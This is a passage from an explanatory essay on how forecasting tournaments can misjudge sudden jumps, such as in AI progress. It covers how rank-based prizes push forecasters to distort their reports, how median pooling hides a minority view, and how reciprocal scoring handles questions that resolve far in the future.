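Under a proper score, honest forecasts give the lowest expected loss, but they don't always give the best chance of finishing first. Suppose 20 forecasters answer one question about a jump, and all believe it has a 10% chance. The best score wins a prize, and tied forecasters split it equally. If everyone reports 10%, each expects 5% of the prize. But someone who reports 9% wins the whole prize unless a jump comes, so the others have to go lower too, until everyone reports 0%. Someone who then switches to 100% has a 10% chance of winning the whole prize, which is twice the expected 5% from an equal split.

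Although all 20 people believe the probability is 10%, the contest reaches a stable state when 18 of them report 0% and two report 100%. The 18 share the prize 90% of the time, and the two share it the other 10%. Each person still expects 5% of the prize, and nobody can gain by switching.

Rank prizes therefore reward bold forecasts both for and against a jump, and they favour exaggerating the chance of a jump when most competitors have dismissed it. Sempere and Lawsen cite a 2007 proof by Lichtendahl and Winkler that forecasters distort their reports in two-person contests, and a 2021 paper by Witkowski and colleagues that reviews the wider literature.

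To see how large the effect is with more questions, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numeric questions, 30 ordinary players and one perfect forecaster who knew the true distributions. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when misstating the spread on two questions. This was the best of many distortions Sempere and Lawsen tried, so the true gain may be slightly smaller. With more than about ten questions, the advantage of distorting one of them was much smaller.

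But in a larger simulation with 30 questions and 100 players, the perfect forecaster reached the top five only about 10% of the time, while some less accurate players did so about 15% of the time. A top rank requires an unusually good score, so players can benefit from more variable scores even if their average gets worse.

One solution is a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, people have little reason to work hard on their forecasts, but if it rises too steeply, the original problem returns.

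Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score. Forecasters with negative totals get nothing. Squaring rewards variable totals, but the effect is small in a long contest. Suppose everyone else gives a jump a 1% chance and one forecaster believes the chance is 10%. That forecaster gets the highest expected square by reporting about 12% if they expect a total of 1,000 from the other questions, or 10.4% if they expect 5,000. According to Metaculus, the winner of the spring 2026 contest for AI forecasters scored a total of 5,442 on 288 questions. The distortion could be larger if one breakthrough decided many questions at once, although Metaculus typically gives strongly correlated questions less weight.

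Status can have the same effect as money. Metaculus gives medals to the top 5% of forecasters, and Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of forecasters on its public site.

Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing evidence. The organisers of Metaculus' AI progress tournament, which had a $50,000 prize pool, eventually required participants to post at least three comments each. Sempere and Lawsen heard from one of the site's top ten forecasters, who said they had started commenting less, especially in contests with prizes. A forecaster with good evidence of a coming jump gains most by keeping it private, which delays the change in everyone else's forecasts.

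### How pooling can erase a minority

People who use these platforms often look only at the combined forecast. Metaculus takes the median of forecasts on yes-or-no questions but averages the distributions on numeric questions. It also gives recent predictions more weight in its main public forecast.

Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters report the Trend forecast, while the other 20 put half their probability on the same main curve and half on the range from 40 to 100. The average of the 100 distributions has 10% in the second hump, so it matches the Jump forecast if we ignore the small minimums that Metaculus adds. Now suppose the site asks the same people whether the score will reach 40. The first 80 give 0.1%, the lowest probability it allows, and the other 20 give 50%, so the median is 0.1%.

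| Combined forecast | Chance of 40 or more | Log loss, jump | Log loss, no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of yes-or-no forecasts | 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| Average of distributions | 10% | 2.30 | 0.105 |

So the same crowd seems to dismiss a jump on one question and take it seriously on the other. The median wouldn't change if the minority became certain of a jump or grew from 20 people to 49.

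The median does protect the combined forecast from careless or mischievous entries. If five of the 100 forecasters put half their probability on a jump by mistake, they put 2.5% of the average forecast's probability there. Which method scores better depends on whether the minority is right. With the numbers in the table, the average has the lower expected log loss if jumps happen more than about 2.2% of the time.

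Platforms could also average yes-or-no forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative started with a simple mean but planned to give more weight to people with good track records. That weighting could bring the problem back for jumps, because people who give jumps a low probability have the best record until the first one happens.

Scoring rules can also strengthen the majority view. Sempere and Lawsen show that, when Brier scores are measured relative to other forecasters, someone who knows nothing about a question does better by copying the crowd's average than by leaving the question blank. On a site that publishes the median, people who copy it move the middle of the group further from the minority.

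### Questions that resolve too late

Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers. Karger and colleagues propose randomly assigning people with excellent records to separate teams and asking each team to predict the other's median forecast. Forecasters could then get their scores within days, even on a question about an event 25 years away.

Under this method, if forecasters think the other team will study the same evidence and report its best guess, their own best guess of the truth is also their best prediction of that team's answer. But if each team expects the other to extend the trend without much thought, both score best by extending it. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and low-effort guessing impractical or unattractive.

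Even if everyone works hard, the median can fail to reflect a minority who expect a jump. If the other team is divided like the crowd of 100, its median chance of a jump is 0.1%, so a forecaster who privately believes 50% gets the best score by predicting 0.1%. Asking forecasters to predict the other team's average instead would raise the best answer to 10% and give them a reason to work out how many others expect a jump.

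Karger and colleagues' favourable test of reciprocal scoring used questions whose answers they could check, so it doesn't show that the method works for jumps most forecasters fail to foresee. They recommend treating reciprocal scores as imperfect substitutes for scores based on outcomes, and pairing each long-range question with a reciprocal version so that organisers can eventually compare the two. For AI, an organiser could add questions that resolve within a year, so that forecasters who correctly disagree with everyone else get credit.
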